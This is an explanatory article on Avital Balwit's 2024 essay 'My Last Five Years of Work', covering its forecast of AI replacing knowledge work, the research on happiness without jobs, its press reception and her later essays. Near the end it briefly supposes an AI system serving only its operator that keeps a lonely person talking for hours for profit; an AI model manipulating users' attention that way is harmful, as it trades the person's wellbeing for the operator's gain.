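# Avital Balwit's "My Last Five Years of Work": the 2024 essay, its argument and its reception

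## The author, the magazine and the forecast of May 2024

*My Last Five Years of Work* is an essay of about 4,500 words by Avital Balwit, then 25 and chief of staff to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The magazine Palladium published it on 17 May 2024. Balwit forecast that AI would soon outperform people at computer work, and that her own working life might end within a few years as a result. She also asked whether people could be happy without jobs. According to a note at the end of the essay, she wrote it in a personal capacity.

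Anthropic makes Claude, a family of language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can produce and analyse text and code. Fortune (2024) put the company's value at more than $18 billion in June 2024 and named Google and Amazon among its backers. Palladium is a non-partisan magazine on the future of governance and society, founded in San Francisco in 2018. The nonprofit American Governance Foundation publishes it with money from readers and philanthropic grants. The magazine mostly publishes long essays, including Balwit's, which discusses other people's studies but has no forecasting model or data of its own.

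Balwit had earned money from freelance writing, a skill she now considered arguably obsolete. She had taken up the subject of AI's effects before she joined Anthropic. At the University of Virginia she studied political and social thought and cognitive science, and in 2020 she won a Rhodes Scholarship, which pays for postgraduate study at Oxford. She wanted to work there on existential risks, meaning catastrophes that could cause human extinction, then go to law school and into government. In the University of Virginia's article *Avital Balwit, UVA’s 55th Rhodes Scholar, Seeks to Prevent ‘Existential Risk’*, the economist Anton Korinek described her interest in what advanced AI might do to humanity. He named mass unemployment that would destroy most people's livelihoods as one possibility.

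The two later wrote *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), which separates direct alignment, where an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it pursues society's goals and takes into account everyone it affects. One of the paper's examples is a recommendation system that holds users' attention, as its owner wants, but increases political polarisation. Job losses from automation could follow the same pattern, with the employer satisfied and other people harmed, though the 2024 essay does not make this argument.

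Meanwhile, in *Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) asked how a society should share out work and income if machines made labour redundant. Balwit's essay has much in common with their work. She writes of "nostalgic jobs", in which customers prefer a person, and credits the phrase only to "some"; Korinek and Juelfs had used it in a March 2023 presentation. Like them, she lists social connection, meaning and political stability among the things that work provides besides money. She probably drew on their work, though she does not cite it.

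### Three years or five

The essay's title refers to five years, but its second sentence reads, "These next three years might be the last few years that I work." Counted from publication, the five years end in May 2029 and the three years in May 2027. Balwit does not explain the difference.

Alan D. Thompson, a writer on AI, attributes the mismatch to a change of title. He keeps an archive copy headed *My last three years of work* (2024), where he states that the essay first appeared under that name and that "three" later became "five". He gives no evidence for this, and the available evidence suggests otherwise. The blog Climateer Investing reposted the opening on the day of publication, under the heading *The Obsolescence of Knowledge Work* (2024), and its copy already has "Five" in the title and "three" in the text. The essay's web address, listed in the *'Anthropic' directory* on the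 website of the writer Gwern Branwen, also contains the date and the words "my last five years of work". Publishing software usually builds such an address from the title when an article first goes up. A "three" title might still have existed in a draft, or for a few hours on the first day, but the repost makes a later renaming unlikely.

Palladium's website prints two dates for the essay. The second almost certainly comes from the site's software and is no sign that anyone republished or revised the essay. In July 2026 Balwit's author page showed 17 May 2024 followed by 21 July 2026. By November the second date in Palladium's list of articles had changed to 20 October 2026, and every neighbouring article also had a second date in October. Articles that Palladium ran between December 2024 and April 2025 had second dates in October or at the start of November 2026. The opening paragraphs are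 the same in the 2024 repost and in Thompson's copy, but the repost stops where the forecast begins, so it is unknown whether anyone has altered the rest.

### From bigger models to remote work

The forecast concerns knowledge work, meaning paid work that consists mainly of reading, analysing, writing, coding or deciding, and that a person can usually do at a computer. In Balwit's assessment, language models in spring 2024 wrote competently on many topics and summarised and analysed texts passably well, but did not yet write long stretches of code or do more than fairly basic mathematics on their own. AI soon moved beyond basic mathematics. In his newsletter *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, dates AI's success on the bar exam to March 2023 and a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad to July 2024, two months after the essay.

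Balwit argues that models improve predictably with better algorithms, more and better data, and more computing power. She expected more of each because labs were enlarging their computing clusters, researchers in a young field kept finding easy improvements, and the models could themselves generate new data. She adds that the improvement will last only until these inputs run out. Her argument relies on "scaling laws", which, in the strict sense, are measured relationships, usually power laws, between a model's error in predicting text and the computing power and data used to train it. They are good support for the claim that the next model will predict text better, but they can't be used to predict when a model will be able to prepare a tax return unsupervised, and the essay has no figures connecting the two.

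She then explains why progress looks jerky from outside by comparing making a model to baking a cake. Developers mix the batter (data and algorithms) and bake it, which is pretraining, a run of several months on a large number of computers. They then add the frosting, or "post-training", which can make the model more harmless or honest, or better at a particular skill. Most of the capability comes from pretraining, and a developer who wants a more capable model has to start again. Balwit concludes that when models seem to have stalled, people should assume that the next one is still being trained.

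The analogy was fair for 2024, and she limits it with the words "at least right now". Labs have since put large amounts of computing power into reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward that would be frosting in her analogy. The conclusion about plateaus is weaker. A pause before a better model looks the same from outside as a pause because the inputs have run out, so an observer cannot use the rule to tell them apart.

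Balwit thinks that knowledge workers judge AI by the wrong standard. They point out that it has not written an award-winning book or patented an invention, and she answers that most people have not either. For her, the economic test is whether the model does better than "the human who would otherwise do that task". She therefore dismisses the missing prizes but takes the complaints about code and mathematics seriously, because ordinary employees do need those skills. This is the most useful idea in the forecast because it lowers the threshold from genius to the average hire, a level that a model can reach much sooner.

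Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do essentially any cognitive task a person can do, lies beyond that threshold. Balwit uses the term without defining it, but she describes the field's shared goal as a system that can do anything, and expects the field to reach it "soon". The economic literature is also imprecise. *What will remain for people to do* points out that it uses *transformative AI*, *AGI* and *superintelligence* as names for much more capable systems. Forecasts of when AGI would arrive varied widely. Korinek and Juelfs listed 2029 for the inventor Ray Kurzweil and for Elon Musk, the mid-2040s from one survey of researchers, and even odds by the 2060s from another. Balwit's "soon" belongs at the early end of this range, as the five years in her title run to 2029.

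### Who goes first

Balwit expects AI to take over remote work first, because she thinks it will do better at "essentially anything that a remote worker can do". She says companies have largely automated copywriting, tax preparation and customer service, or soon will, and she sees automation beginning in software development and contract law. All of these jobs involve taking in information, making sense of it and writing something based on it, which is what language models do.

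Balwit expects regulated fields such as medicine and the civil service to keep employing people for longer, though in shrinking numbers and alongside AI systems. Manual trades have much more time, because robotics is improving more slowly than software. Electricians, gardeners, plumbers, jewellery makers, hair stylists and people who repair ironwork or make stained glass can expect to work for "much longer than five more years".

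The final group is jobs in which customers want a human being even if an AI system could do the work as well or better. Balwit's examples include counsellors, doulas (who support women through childbirth), carers for the elderly, babysitters, preschool teachers, priests and sex workers. She gives this group no date and does not formally rank it behind the trades, but her reasons imply that these jobs would outlast them, since good enough robots could replace plumbers but customers would still want a human priest.

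The forecast is worded more carefully than the title. Balwit writes that the technology seems likely to end employment as she knows it, "should it arrive", and that her next three years of work "might" be the last. Only her statements about her own career and about manual workers include a number of years. She gives no year for AGI and no estimate of how many jobs will go. She hardly hedges about capability, writing that AI systems "will continue to improve at all cognitive tasks".

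In an easily missed caveat, Balwit also allows that most adults might still have jobs after office work has largely gone. Real wages in the remaining occupations might stay high enough to support most people, with about the same share of adults in the labour force as now. She suggests this could happen through deflation, since a smaller pay packet would buy as much as before if AI made goods and services cheaper.

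### From what models can do to what employers will do

Even when a model can do a job, an employer has to decide whether to replace the worker. Balwit moves from what models can do to the loss of jobs without arguing for that step. She describes tasks that models can perform as "ripe for replacement", and a few paragraphs later writes that automation "rolls out across these industries". She compares models with the person who would otherwise do the task, much as an employer would, but only on the quality of the work. An employer also has to consider what the system costs, who is responsible for its mistakes, and whether cheaper output would bring in enough new business to keep the staff.

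Korinek and Juelfs had already separated the two claims formally. Let F(ℓ, m) be the output of an economy with labour ℓ and machines m. Labour is technologically substitutable if some quantity of extra machines, Δm, could always make up for its absence:

F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m)

This condition does not involve costs. Labour is economically redundant in the strong sense only if the extra machines also cost less than the bare subsistence of the workers they replace, so that Δm < c₀ℓ, where c₀ is the subsistence cost of one unit of labour. In the weaker sense, labour is redundant if F_ℓ(ℓ, m) < c₀, where F_ℓ is the output that a little more labour would add, which sets the wage in a competitive market. Some jobs may then survive, but the wage is too low to keep a worker alive. Korinek and Juelfs expect strong redundancy to come later than substitutability, because it requires machines to be cheap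 as well as capable.

Balwit argues for substitutability, and in the near term only for work done at a computer. An end to employment would require something closer to redundancy. Korinek and Juelfs also collected the standard objections to redundancy, among them that new jobs appear and that comparative advantage protects workers. The comparative advantage objection is that even an AI system that is better at everything is worth more in some uses than in others, so while computing power is scarce, it will go to the most valuable uses first and leave other tasks to people. Balwit mainly addresses another objection on their list, the preference for human providers.

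Economists were making a different case about the same technology. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, published three months before Balwit's essay, Autor (2024) argued that AI need not destroy jobs and could extend expertise to more workers. In contract law, for instance, a capable model might allow people with less training to do work that now needs a lawyer. That would lower some lawyers' fees, but it would not end employment in the field.

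Adam Ozimek's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, goes further with the exception that Balwit grants. It observes that many jobs have survived for years after the technology to automate them arrived, because customers like dealing with people. This is good evidence that people can keep jobs long after machines become able to do them. It is weaker evidence about copywriting and tax returns, the jobs Balwit expects to go first, because few customers care who does that work.

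Balwit calls the overall effects of AGI difficult to forecast. Rather than work out the economics, she assumes that universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone without conditions) or some other transfer will meet people's material needs, a step she admits "may feel like cheating". She then spends most of the essay on how people would feel without work.

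## The case that people could be happy without jobs

Balwit asks whether people could be at least as happy without work as they are now, assuming that transfers give them a secure income and that AGI is "relatively-aligned", meaning that it does roughly what people want. The second assumption appears only in the essay's final paragraph, where she reasons that if everyone is out of work and this is one of their main worries, they must have built such a system.

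Balwit accepts that unemployment today tends to make people "sadder, sicker, and more anxious", but doubts that it has to. She attributes the harm to lost income, shame at not working when people feel they should, and free time that they use badly. Transfers would replace the income, shame should fade if almost nobody works, and people could learn to use their time well. Her conclusion follows if these three causes explain nearly all of the harm. But most of her evidence comes from people who were out of work for a short time, who had a job to go back to, or whose neighbours were still working.

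### Lost money

People in poor health are more likely to lose their jobs and to stay out of work, so a simple comparison of employed and unemployed people overstates the damage. To get around this, Balwit turns to the collapse of the Spanish construction industry, which cost people their jobs whatever their health. Farré, Fasani and Mueller (2018), in *Feeling Useless*, used about 25,000 responses from working-age people in the Spanish health surveys of 2006 and 2011. They sorted respondents into 204 groups by sex, province and whether they were under 40, and predicted each group's job losses from its earlier dependence on building work:

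Z(c, t) = s(c) × g(t)

Here s(c) is the share of group c's workers who were in construction in 2000, and g(t) is the national growth in construction employment in year t. Neither number depends on any individual's health, so differences in health that vary with Z are probably effects of unemployment.

Balwit reports that unemployment raised the likelihood of poorer health by about 15% and of a mental disorder by about a third. Those figures are correct, but they describe the effect of a ten-point rise in the unemployment rate averaged over everyone in the group, including people who kept their jobs. Such a rise added about three percentage points to the share of people reporting poor health and three to the share with a mental disorder, which averaged between 8 and 9%. If only those who lost work were harmed, as the method assumes, each of them became roughly 30 points more likely to have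 a mental disorder, which is far more harm than a reader of the essay would think.

The Spanish data cannot show how much of this was due to money. American evidence from the pandemic is more useful on that question, and it supports Balwit. Schneider, Harknett and Gailliot, in *COVID-19 Employment Shocks and Safety Net Expansion*, surveyed 15,219 service workers and followed 3,307 of them over time. Job loss harmed health and wellbeing overall, but unemployed people whose benefits fully replaced their wages did no worse than those who stayed in work. The comparison is tilted in Balwit's favour, because those who stayed in work were serving the public during a pandemic. Even so, it is good evidence that a secure income removes much of the short-term harm of losing a job.

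### Shame

Balwit relies on two studies of people who lost work through no fault of their own as evidence about the effect of shame. The first, *A Forced Vacation* (Schieman, Mai and colleagues, 2022), looked at Canadians on temporary layoff early in the pandemic, when about a million workers were in that position. The standard theory of stress predicted that these workers would feel more distress, but the researchers proposed that they would at first feel less. They used surveys and interviews to test this.

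In April 2020 the laid-off workers reported less distress than people still in work, though the gap had closed by May. Many described the time as a forced holiday. They blamed themselves less because layoffs were so common, and government support, savings and lower spending eased financial strain. Stress rose later in the pandemic. Balwit suggests that long unemployment may differ from short unemployment, or that savings were running out, which would not matter under a real basic income. Both explanations are plausible, but the workers also expected to return to their jobs. Time off is pleasant partly because it is temporary, and the essay is about permanent job loss.

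The second study compares layoffs, in which an employer picks out individuals, with plant closures, in which everyone loses their job. Brand, Levy and Gallo (2007), in *Effects of Layoffs and Plant Closings on Depression Among Older Workers*, followed 4,692 Americans who were employed and aged 51 to 61 in 1992. By 1998, 392 had been laid off and 237 had lost their jobs in a plant closure. The researchers counted each person's depressive symptoms on a scale from zero to eight. They expected layoffs to do more harm because being laid off feels like a personal failing.

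The full sample showed the opposite, with closures adding 0.299 symptoms and layoffs 0.199, compared with people who had kept their jobs. The results for men fitted the theory, as their depression rose significantly after layoffs but not after closures. Among women, only closures had a significant effect, and it became marginal once the researchers allowed for differences in education, health and similar factors. The researchers suggest that more of the women in closures were non-white and may have lost employers who discriminated less, but they had too few cases to test this.

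Balwit admits that the women's results leave "something to be desired", then concludes that shame plays a role and that people might be happier if unemployment were nearly universal. This puts a lot of weight on the men, only 107 of whom experienced a closure. Other research gives the theory little support:

- *Job displacement and subjective well-being*, based on American time-use data, found that layoffs and closures lowered women's mood by similar amounts.
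- *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, a systematic review, includes a 2009 study by Salm, who used the same American survey as Brand and colleagues and found no link between business closures and depressive symptoms for either sex combined.
- *Organizational Downsizing and Depressive Symptoms in the European Recession* covered workers in four countries and found that the scale of job cuts made no difference to their symptoms, though its authors wondered whether the spread of layoffs had made people more resilient.

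The Spanish study is the hardest to reconcile with Balwit's argument, because the workers were not to blame for losing their jobs and many others lost theirs too. In some regions, half of the construction firms closed at about the same time. By her reasoning, this should have made unemployment easier to bear, but Farré and colleagues argue that it made it harder. After an ordinary closure, the people who suffer most from unemployment can search hardest for work and find it soonest, but in Spain they had no jobs to go to. Unemployed people there became about 22 percentage points more likely to say they were playing a less useful part in things than usual.

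Spain is still an imperfect test, because most Spaniards had jobs, and the unemployed had lost income and presumably felt that they ought to be working. Balwit describes a society in which people no longer feel that obligation, and researchers can't observe such a society by studying a recession.

### Free time

Balwit points out that working hours have fallen for 150 years as countries have grown richer, and reasonably asks why they should stop falling at 40 hours a week. The gains from a shorter week are evidence for shortening it further, but they provide little evidence about how people would fare with no work at all.

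Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield (2021), in *Having Too Little or Too Much Time*, looked for a point at which free time stops helping. Among 13,639 working Americans, life satisfaction rose with free time up to about two hours a day and then levelled off. Their second dataset contained time diaries from 21,736 Americans, with and without jobs, who also rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Wellbeing was highest among people with two to five hours of free time and lower among those with more. The pattern held for workers and non-workers separately, and also when the researchers left out the unemployed or people over 66.

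Beyond a certain amount, more solitary or unproductive leisure was associated with lower wellbeing, but the researchers found no such decline for social time or for "productive" time, which included exercise, hobbies and sport with children. Balwit concludes that people's happiness after AGI will depend on how they use their time, not on how much they have.

Balwit slightly misdescribes the result when she writes that participants "reported" that no amount of social or productive time would be too much. Participants only recorded their day and rated their lives, and the researchers drew that conclusion from the answers. For productive leisure, the relationship changed at about 13 minutes a day, so the data provide little evidence about people who would fill whole days with it. The diaries also cannot show cause and effect, and two further experiments, in which people imagined having different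 amounts of time, only partly address this. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers warned against giving up all obligations, because entirely free days might leave people just as unhappy as having too little time.

The effect is small, which is more encouraging for Balwit. Above the turning point of roughly three and a half hours, each extra free hour went with a drop of 0.041 of a step on the ladder. Someone with twelve free hours would be about 0.3 of a step below someone with five, whereas married people were nearly 0.6 of a step above unmarried people. Free time explained only 0.3% of the variation in wellbeing. Universal joblessness might also make social time easier to arrange, since friends would be free on the same days, whereas unemployed people today are often free when everyone else is working.

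Retirement is the closest most people come to permanent leisure, and studies of how it affects health conflict. Balwit cites Dave, Rashad and Spasojevic, who used American data from 1992 to 2005. They found that retirement increased difficulties with mobility and daily activities by 5–16% and illness by 5–6%, and worsened mental health by 6–9%. Marriage, exercise and part-time work reduced the harm. Balwit also cites the French GAZEL study, which followed about 15,000 people from seven years before retirement to seven years after. Their risk of major chronic disease did not change, and they became considerably less tired and depressed. She also mentions studies in which men in urban China and in England felt better after retiring.

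People who choose to retire differ from people whose work disappears. *Involuntary Retirement and Depression Among Adults* pooled four studies with 14,604 participants and found that people who retired involuntarily were 31% more likely to become depressed than those still employed. Some of that may reflect earlier depression, which the same analysis found makes involuntary retirement more likely. Retirees also have a career to look back on and usually feel they have earned their pension, which would not be true of a 25-year-old whose occupation has vanished.

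Balwit's evidence on women is weaker still. Their share in the formal American labour force rose from 18% in 1890 to 57% in 2016, yet their reported happiness fell in surveys from the 1970s to the 2000s, both in absolute terms and relative to men's. She acknowledges that this does not prove women would be happy to leave work. Too much else changed over those decades for the trend to be strong evidence either way.

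### Work separated from the wage

In an experiment, unlike in these surveys, researchers can give some people work and others the same money without it. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Balwit does not cite the study, though it bears directly on her question.

The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps to three groups for eight weeks. One group received 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering short surveys. A second received 450 taka (about $5.30) for the same surveys, which the researchers estimated was enough to at least double a person's weekly consumption. The third earned an average of 450 taka a week by working. On about three days a week, they walked around their block four times and recorded what fifteen neighbours were doing, which took about two and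 a half hours a day.

Work raised an index of psychological and social wellbeing by 0.21 units compared with the first group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The index combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and stability. Workers also felt physically healthier and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. After the eight weeks, the researchers offered them another week of work. About 70% were willing to work it unpaid, and more than half preferred unpaid work to an easy alternative that paid 200 taka, roughly the average refugee's savings.

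This is the best evidence against the idea that shame and boredom would be the only problems left for jobless people who had a basic income. Formal employment was illegal for the refugees, and only 11% had worked in the previous month, so joblessness was normal and nobody's fault, yet work still helped them. Relief from boredom does not seem to explain the benefit either, because those who had been most idle gained no more than the others, and workers and cash recipients reported spending their time in much the same way.

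The benefit seems to have come from feeling valuable to one's family. Work raised people's ranking of their own value at home, and any effect on their standing in the community largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for that ranking. Men gained the most from work, and cash alone lowered their sense of worth within the family. Women felt more valuable with either work or cash. This pattern is compatible with Balwit's view, because it suggests that the men still judged themselves as breadwinners even where almost nobody could be one. That expectation might weaken over a generation or two, but the camp shows that it can persist after the jobs are gone.

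Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results too widely. The participants were poor, socially conservative and forcibly displaced, 78% of them screened as depressed at the start, and the job was part-time with an undemanding employer. The whole effect came from just seven or eight hours of work a week, which supports Balwit's doubts about the 40-hour week more than it supports a life without work.

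### Aristocrats, the Culture and bad ballet

Balwit cites the landed gentry of the early modern period as a class of people who lived without jobs. They did a little estate management and some politics, and otherwise spent their days on balls, hunting, reading, art, letters and friends. She concedes that no good survey data exist, but thinks "hedonically, they seem to have been fine". She also suspects some "implicit classism" in the worry that ordinary people, unlike the rich, must be kept busy.

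The charge of classism is a good one, and the comparison with the gentry shows that people can build a full social life without employment. It is much less helpful on status. Balwit counts status among the goods that work provides, but she hardly says what would replace it. The gentry's leisure was itself a mark of rank because most people around them had to work, often on their land. Leisure would not distinguish anyone if everyone had it. The gentry's income also came from property they owned, whereas Balwit's future citizens would depend on transfers.

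Balwit comes closer to the problem when she discusses the Culture, the spacefaring society in Iain Banks's science fiction novels. Its citizens have everything they could reasonably ask for except, Banks writes, a way to satisfy "the urge not to feel useless". For that they have Contact, an organisation that studies less advanced civilisations and sometimes interferes in them. Balwit asks what would happen when that work ran out, and whether people would still explore the stars if machines could do it better. A novel cannot settle this, but Banks's phrase closely matches what unemployed Spaniards told the health survey.

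Balwit's own answer is that people already do many things that others do better. She dances ballet for the joy of it, although she knows she will never be a prima ballerina. She counsels friends and family, although a trained therapist might do it better, because it matters to them that she is the one helping. She writes partly for pleasure and partly because she thinks it makes her a better person. A well-known AI researcher told her that he was preparing for life after AGI by taking up jiu-jitsu, surfing and other activities he was not especially good at.

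Of these reasons, the one about relationships best fits the refugee experiment. If people mainly miss being valuable to those close to them, caring for children, friends and parents could provide much of what a job does now, and Balwit expects people to keep wanting humans for such care. Ballet is a weaker substitute because nobody depends on it. It gives her joy, but she does it alongside a demanding job that already gives her status and a purpose, so her example doesn't show whether hobbies alone would be enough.

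Balwit expects AI to go beyond human ability, and argues at the end of the essay that systems good enough to replace people should also be good enough to help them find meaning. She admits that this "may sound self-serving or wishful", and says it holds only if unhappiness and loss of purpose have solutions and intelligence can find them.

It also requires social alignment, in the sense of Balwit's earlier paper with Korinek. A system that served only its operator might keep a lonely person talking for hours because that makes the operator money, even if the person would be better off seeing friends. Even a socially aligned system may be unable to supply some of what people want. It could introduce someone to a choir or help repair a friendship, but it could not make them needed for work that it already does better.

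## How readers responded, and what Balwit wrote next

Fortune covered the essay for a general business audience on 4 June 2024, eighteen days after Palladium published it. In *25-year-old Anthropic employee says she may only have 3 years left...*, Royle (2024) quoted Balwit at length but made her forecast sound more certain than it was.

The three years in Royle's headline come from the essay's second sentence, although the figure in the title is five. The headline keeps a "may", but the reason it gives is that AI "will replace her". Royle also includes the essay's conditional phrase, "should it arrive", but only after saying that Balwit believes her job and most others are "destined for obsolescence" and that anyone who disagrees is in denial. Balwit had described denial as the general reaction among knowledge workers, and she wrote "If I'm right" before asking how to think about the end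 of work.

Royle also changed Balwit's list of threatened work. He names copywriting, tax preparation, customer service, software development and contract law as the jobs that AI will "kill first". Balwit listed only the first three as tasks that are or soon will be heavily automated, and saw just "the beginnings" of this in software and contract law. Royle also turned her tasks into jobs, though Balwit makes the same leap herself.

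Royle leaves out most of what the essay is about, including basic income, the research on unemployment and free time, and the jobs in which customers prefer a person. She keeps the comparison with the landed gentry, under a heading that includes the words "an aristocratic life for all". She also adds several outside predictions, including Goldman Sachs's estimate that AI could replace the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs and McKinsey's that nearly 12 million American workers might have to switch jobs by 2030. The McKinsey figure isn't evidence that employment will end, because people who switch jobs are still working. Royle asked Balwit for comment, but the article contains no reply.

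### A newsletter, a Danish course and a Chinese profile

Other retellings also simplified the dates. SemantisAI, a newsletter that normally summarises court judgments, applied a range of three to five years to most knowledge work, though it kept the word "may". Balwit had given a number of years only for her own career and, as a minimum, for manual work. The newsletter also said she predicted that machines would take over care work later, but her point was that people might still want a human carer even if a machine could do the job.

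Aalborg University in Denmark requires students to read the essay for a course topic on AI and the loss of work. They have to judge whether the five-year timeline is credible and which Danish professions it threatens most. They also consider how a basic income would fit with "flexicurity", the Danish combination of easy hiring and firing, generous unemployment insurance and help with finding a new job. The course wrongly describes basic income as Balwit's solution, when she only assumed it to set the question of money aside.

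The course's best question is whether the Danish government should act differently because unemployment benefits already carry less stigma in Denmark than in the United States. This difference could also be used to test Balwit's argument without waiting for AGI. If shame does as much harm as she thinks, losing a job should hurt Danes less than it hurts Americans with similar savings and benefits.

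In June 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) revisited the essay in an article about Balwit and Anthropic's management. QbitAI credits the essay with making her known in AI circles and says her comparison between a model and the person an employer would otherwise hire is widely quoted. According to QbitAI, most readers only half believed her in 2024, but since then more and more companies have rebuilt their work around AI and Silicon Valley has laid off large numbers of people. The article gives no figures for the layoffs and no evidence that AI caused them. It suggests that the essay had come to seem more plausible, at least to one Chinese outlet, but it is weaker evidence that the forecast was coming true.

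### The objections

Little published criticism names the essay. The most explicit list of objections is in tmfnk's *VIP Avital Balwit* (2025), an unsigned blog summary. It is a weak source because it is formulaic and misquotes the essay's second sentence, changing three years to five, but some of its objections are good.

One criticism is that the essay assumes people's material needs will be met, although paying for this through transfers is a contested policy. Balwit had noted in 2024 that no government had adopted an official plan for such a situation. She went further in her 2025 essay, *Career Advice from the AI Frontier*. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Avital Balwit*, she argues there that if AI eliminates large numbers of jobs, people should receive transfers that protect their dignity and economic security. She does not insist on a universal basic income or claim that redistribution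 will happen automatically. This improves on the 2024 essay because it treats a secure income as something governments would have to provide. Buteau's summary does not address the hardest questions, which are how large the transfers would be and how to fund them.

tmfnk also objects that the hopeful ending depends on AI systems being aligned, which is "far from guaranteed". Balwit is more careful about this in her later work. In Buteau's account, she sees a possible path to longer, healthier and more meaningful lives but says explicitly that nothing guarantees it.

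Two responses bring up Balwit's own position. tmfnk points out that a Rhodes Scholar at an elite AI company has money and connections that most people who lose their jobs would lack. Aalborg University asks students whether working at a leading AI company skews her perspective, and how much weight policymakers should give a personal essay compared with economic research. Neither goes as far as accusing Anthropic of profiting when people believe the forecast, though a company that sells AI to employers obviously could.

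Balwit's replies to this are brief. In 2024 she said only that she was writing in a personal capacity and admitted that her closing hope might sound self-serving. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, Balwit (2026) writes that she has "small but real leverage over how this goes" and sees "some of the future before the rest of the world does". Her position therefore gives her better information than most forecasters have, but also a reason to overrate what her employer is building. In a 2023 essay, *How We Can Regulate AI*, she proposed a registry of advanced chips, advance registration of large training runs, and penalties or a forced stop for developers who broke safety standards. These proposals suggest that she is sincere, but she could still be biased. The best check on her forecast is what happens to employment.

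None of these readers mentions political power, probably the essay's most serious omission. Balwit lists political stability among the things work provides but never returns to it. Workers can strike when employers need them, and governments that depend on taxing wages have a reason to keep people earning. People living on transfers would have neither advantage. They would depend on continued payments from whoever controlled or taxed the machines. Balwit's case for happiness without jobs requires a reliable income, so this problem matters more to that case than whether hobbies are fulfilling.

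### "I was Claude pre-Claude"

On 12 May 2025 The Free Press, an American online publication, ran "AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?", an essay of about 4,000 words by Balwit and the economist Tyler Cowen of George Mason University. Weiss (2025), in *Join Bari Weiss, Tyler Cowen, and Avital Balwit to Talk AI*, called it the most important essay on AI that The Free Press had published. Her praise was also promotion, since she founded the publication and was advertising a live discussion with the two writers.

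The essay argues that AI will cause, in Weiss's summary, "the most profound identity crisis humanity has ever faced", because people will no longer be the most intelligent beings around. Its central questions include what is special about human minds and what would be left for people to do. Unlike the joblessness Balwit wrote about in 2024, this crisis can affect people who keep their jobs, if their self-respect depends on being clever.

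Balwit used herself as the example in the excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *How will AI change what it means to be human?* (2025). She recalled writing memos, strategy documents and talking points at 2,000 words an hour, and called herself "Claude pre-Claude". A year earlier she had described fast writing as "arguably obsolete", and now she dropped the "arguably". She still thought she wrote better than the models, but they were far faster, and she expected their quality to match hers soon and then surpass it. When she used Claude at work, she was impressed by the product and humbled that it so easily did what had once made her feel "uniquely valuable".

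She was still chief of staff when she wrote this, even though her skill had become obsolete, and her other essays help to explain why. In *How I Use Claude* (2024), as Buteau reports, she found that Claude could draft a long email faster than she could if she had few preferences about its content. For a short message, writing the instructions could take as much effort as writing the message. By 2025 she described herself as an editor-in-chief for many of her emails and memos. Her work had shifted from writing drafts to deciding what she wanted and judging the results. This is a useful correction to *My Last Five Years of Work*, but it applies best to people for whom writing is one part of a larger job. A freelance copywriter who sells drafts may have no other part of the job to fall back on.

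Much of the advice in *Career Advice from the AI Frontier* follows from that shift. Balwit tells young workers to get better at setting goals, evaluating results and combining them, and to compare models over time instead of assuming that today's difficult tasks will stay safe from automation. She doubts that one round of retraining will last a career, and suggests shorter, repeated periods of education. Even human supervision of AI may need reconsidering as the systems improve. She therefore advises people to base their self-worth on kindness, courage, persistence and humour as well as intelligence. She writes some pieces without AI because struggling with the ideas develops her thinking, even if the result is no better.

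In the same essay, Balwit separates AI's capability from its adoption, which the 2024 essay had treated as one event. She expects very capable AI within the next few years but is much less certain how quickly it will spread through the economy. This distinction largely concedes the objection that the 2024 essay mistakes capability for replacement, though nobody seems to have published that objection. It also considerably weakens her forecast about jobs, because the three-year and five-year dates would then describe only when AI could do the work, not when employers would stop paying people to do it.

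A later piece, *The Coming Age of Hyper-Mediation*, adds a difficulty for workers who supervise AI. Balwit expects AI systems to produce so much information that people will need other AI systems to interpret it. She thinks this delegation can enrich people's lives, but warns that it requires trust and could make them lose their skills. An editor who has stopped practising may no longer notice errors in a draft.

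Lee Rainie, who directs the Imagining the Digital Future Center, responded to the Free Press essay within days in *The mixed impact AI systems will have on the essence of being human* (2025). He called the essay fascinating and compared it with his centre's 286-page collection of expert opinion, whose contributors disagreed about whether the changes AI brings would be for the better. He also cited research by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin at Stanford, who found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes, such as humour, morality and love, as more essential to human nature. This gives Balwit's advice some support, because it suggests that people readily revise their idea of what makes humans special, though it doesn't show that the revision comforts someone who has just lost a career.

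### Cowen's slower future

Cowen shares Balwit's high opinion of the technology. Introducing their 2025 essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution, he called dismissing AI because it makes things up "the fool's trap of 2025". But he disagrees with her 2024 essay about the consequences. "AI will not bring mass unemployment", he said in a speech in New York in May 2026, but it "will change most jobs". Lichtenberg (2026) reports his reasons in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*. Cowen estimates that 40% to 50% of the American economy, including government, universities, healthcare and nonprofits, will adapt very slowly. He therefore expects AI to raise annual growth from 2% to 2.5%, far below the 20% or 40% that some people in Silicon Valley predict.

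Cowen returned to the question of speed in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind on 8 July 2026. He argued that people will have to rebuild almost every institution around AI, and said that some people he knows at Anthropic think this will happen within a year or two, a view he called "very, very, very wrong" (Cowen, 2026). He did not name Balwit, and added that this was not the company's official position. Her forecast is also narrower, since it concerns jobs and her own career, but her three-year date was then only ten months away.

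Cowen's main evidence is that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well. This shows how long people can take to reorganise around a superior technology, but AI needs much less new wiring, and Cowen expects it to spread faster. Another of his examples suggests faster change. He describes a research institute advertising for one person to do the work of an entire think tank with AI agents, and thinks this is probably possible already. If many organisations hired like that, their former staff would need other work. Cowen relies on comparative advantage to provide it, but comparative advantage does not guarantee that the new jobs would pay as well.

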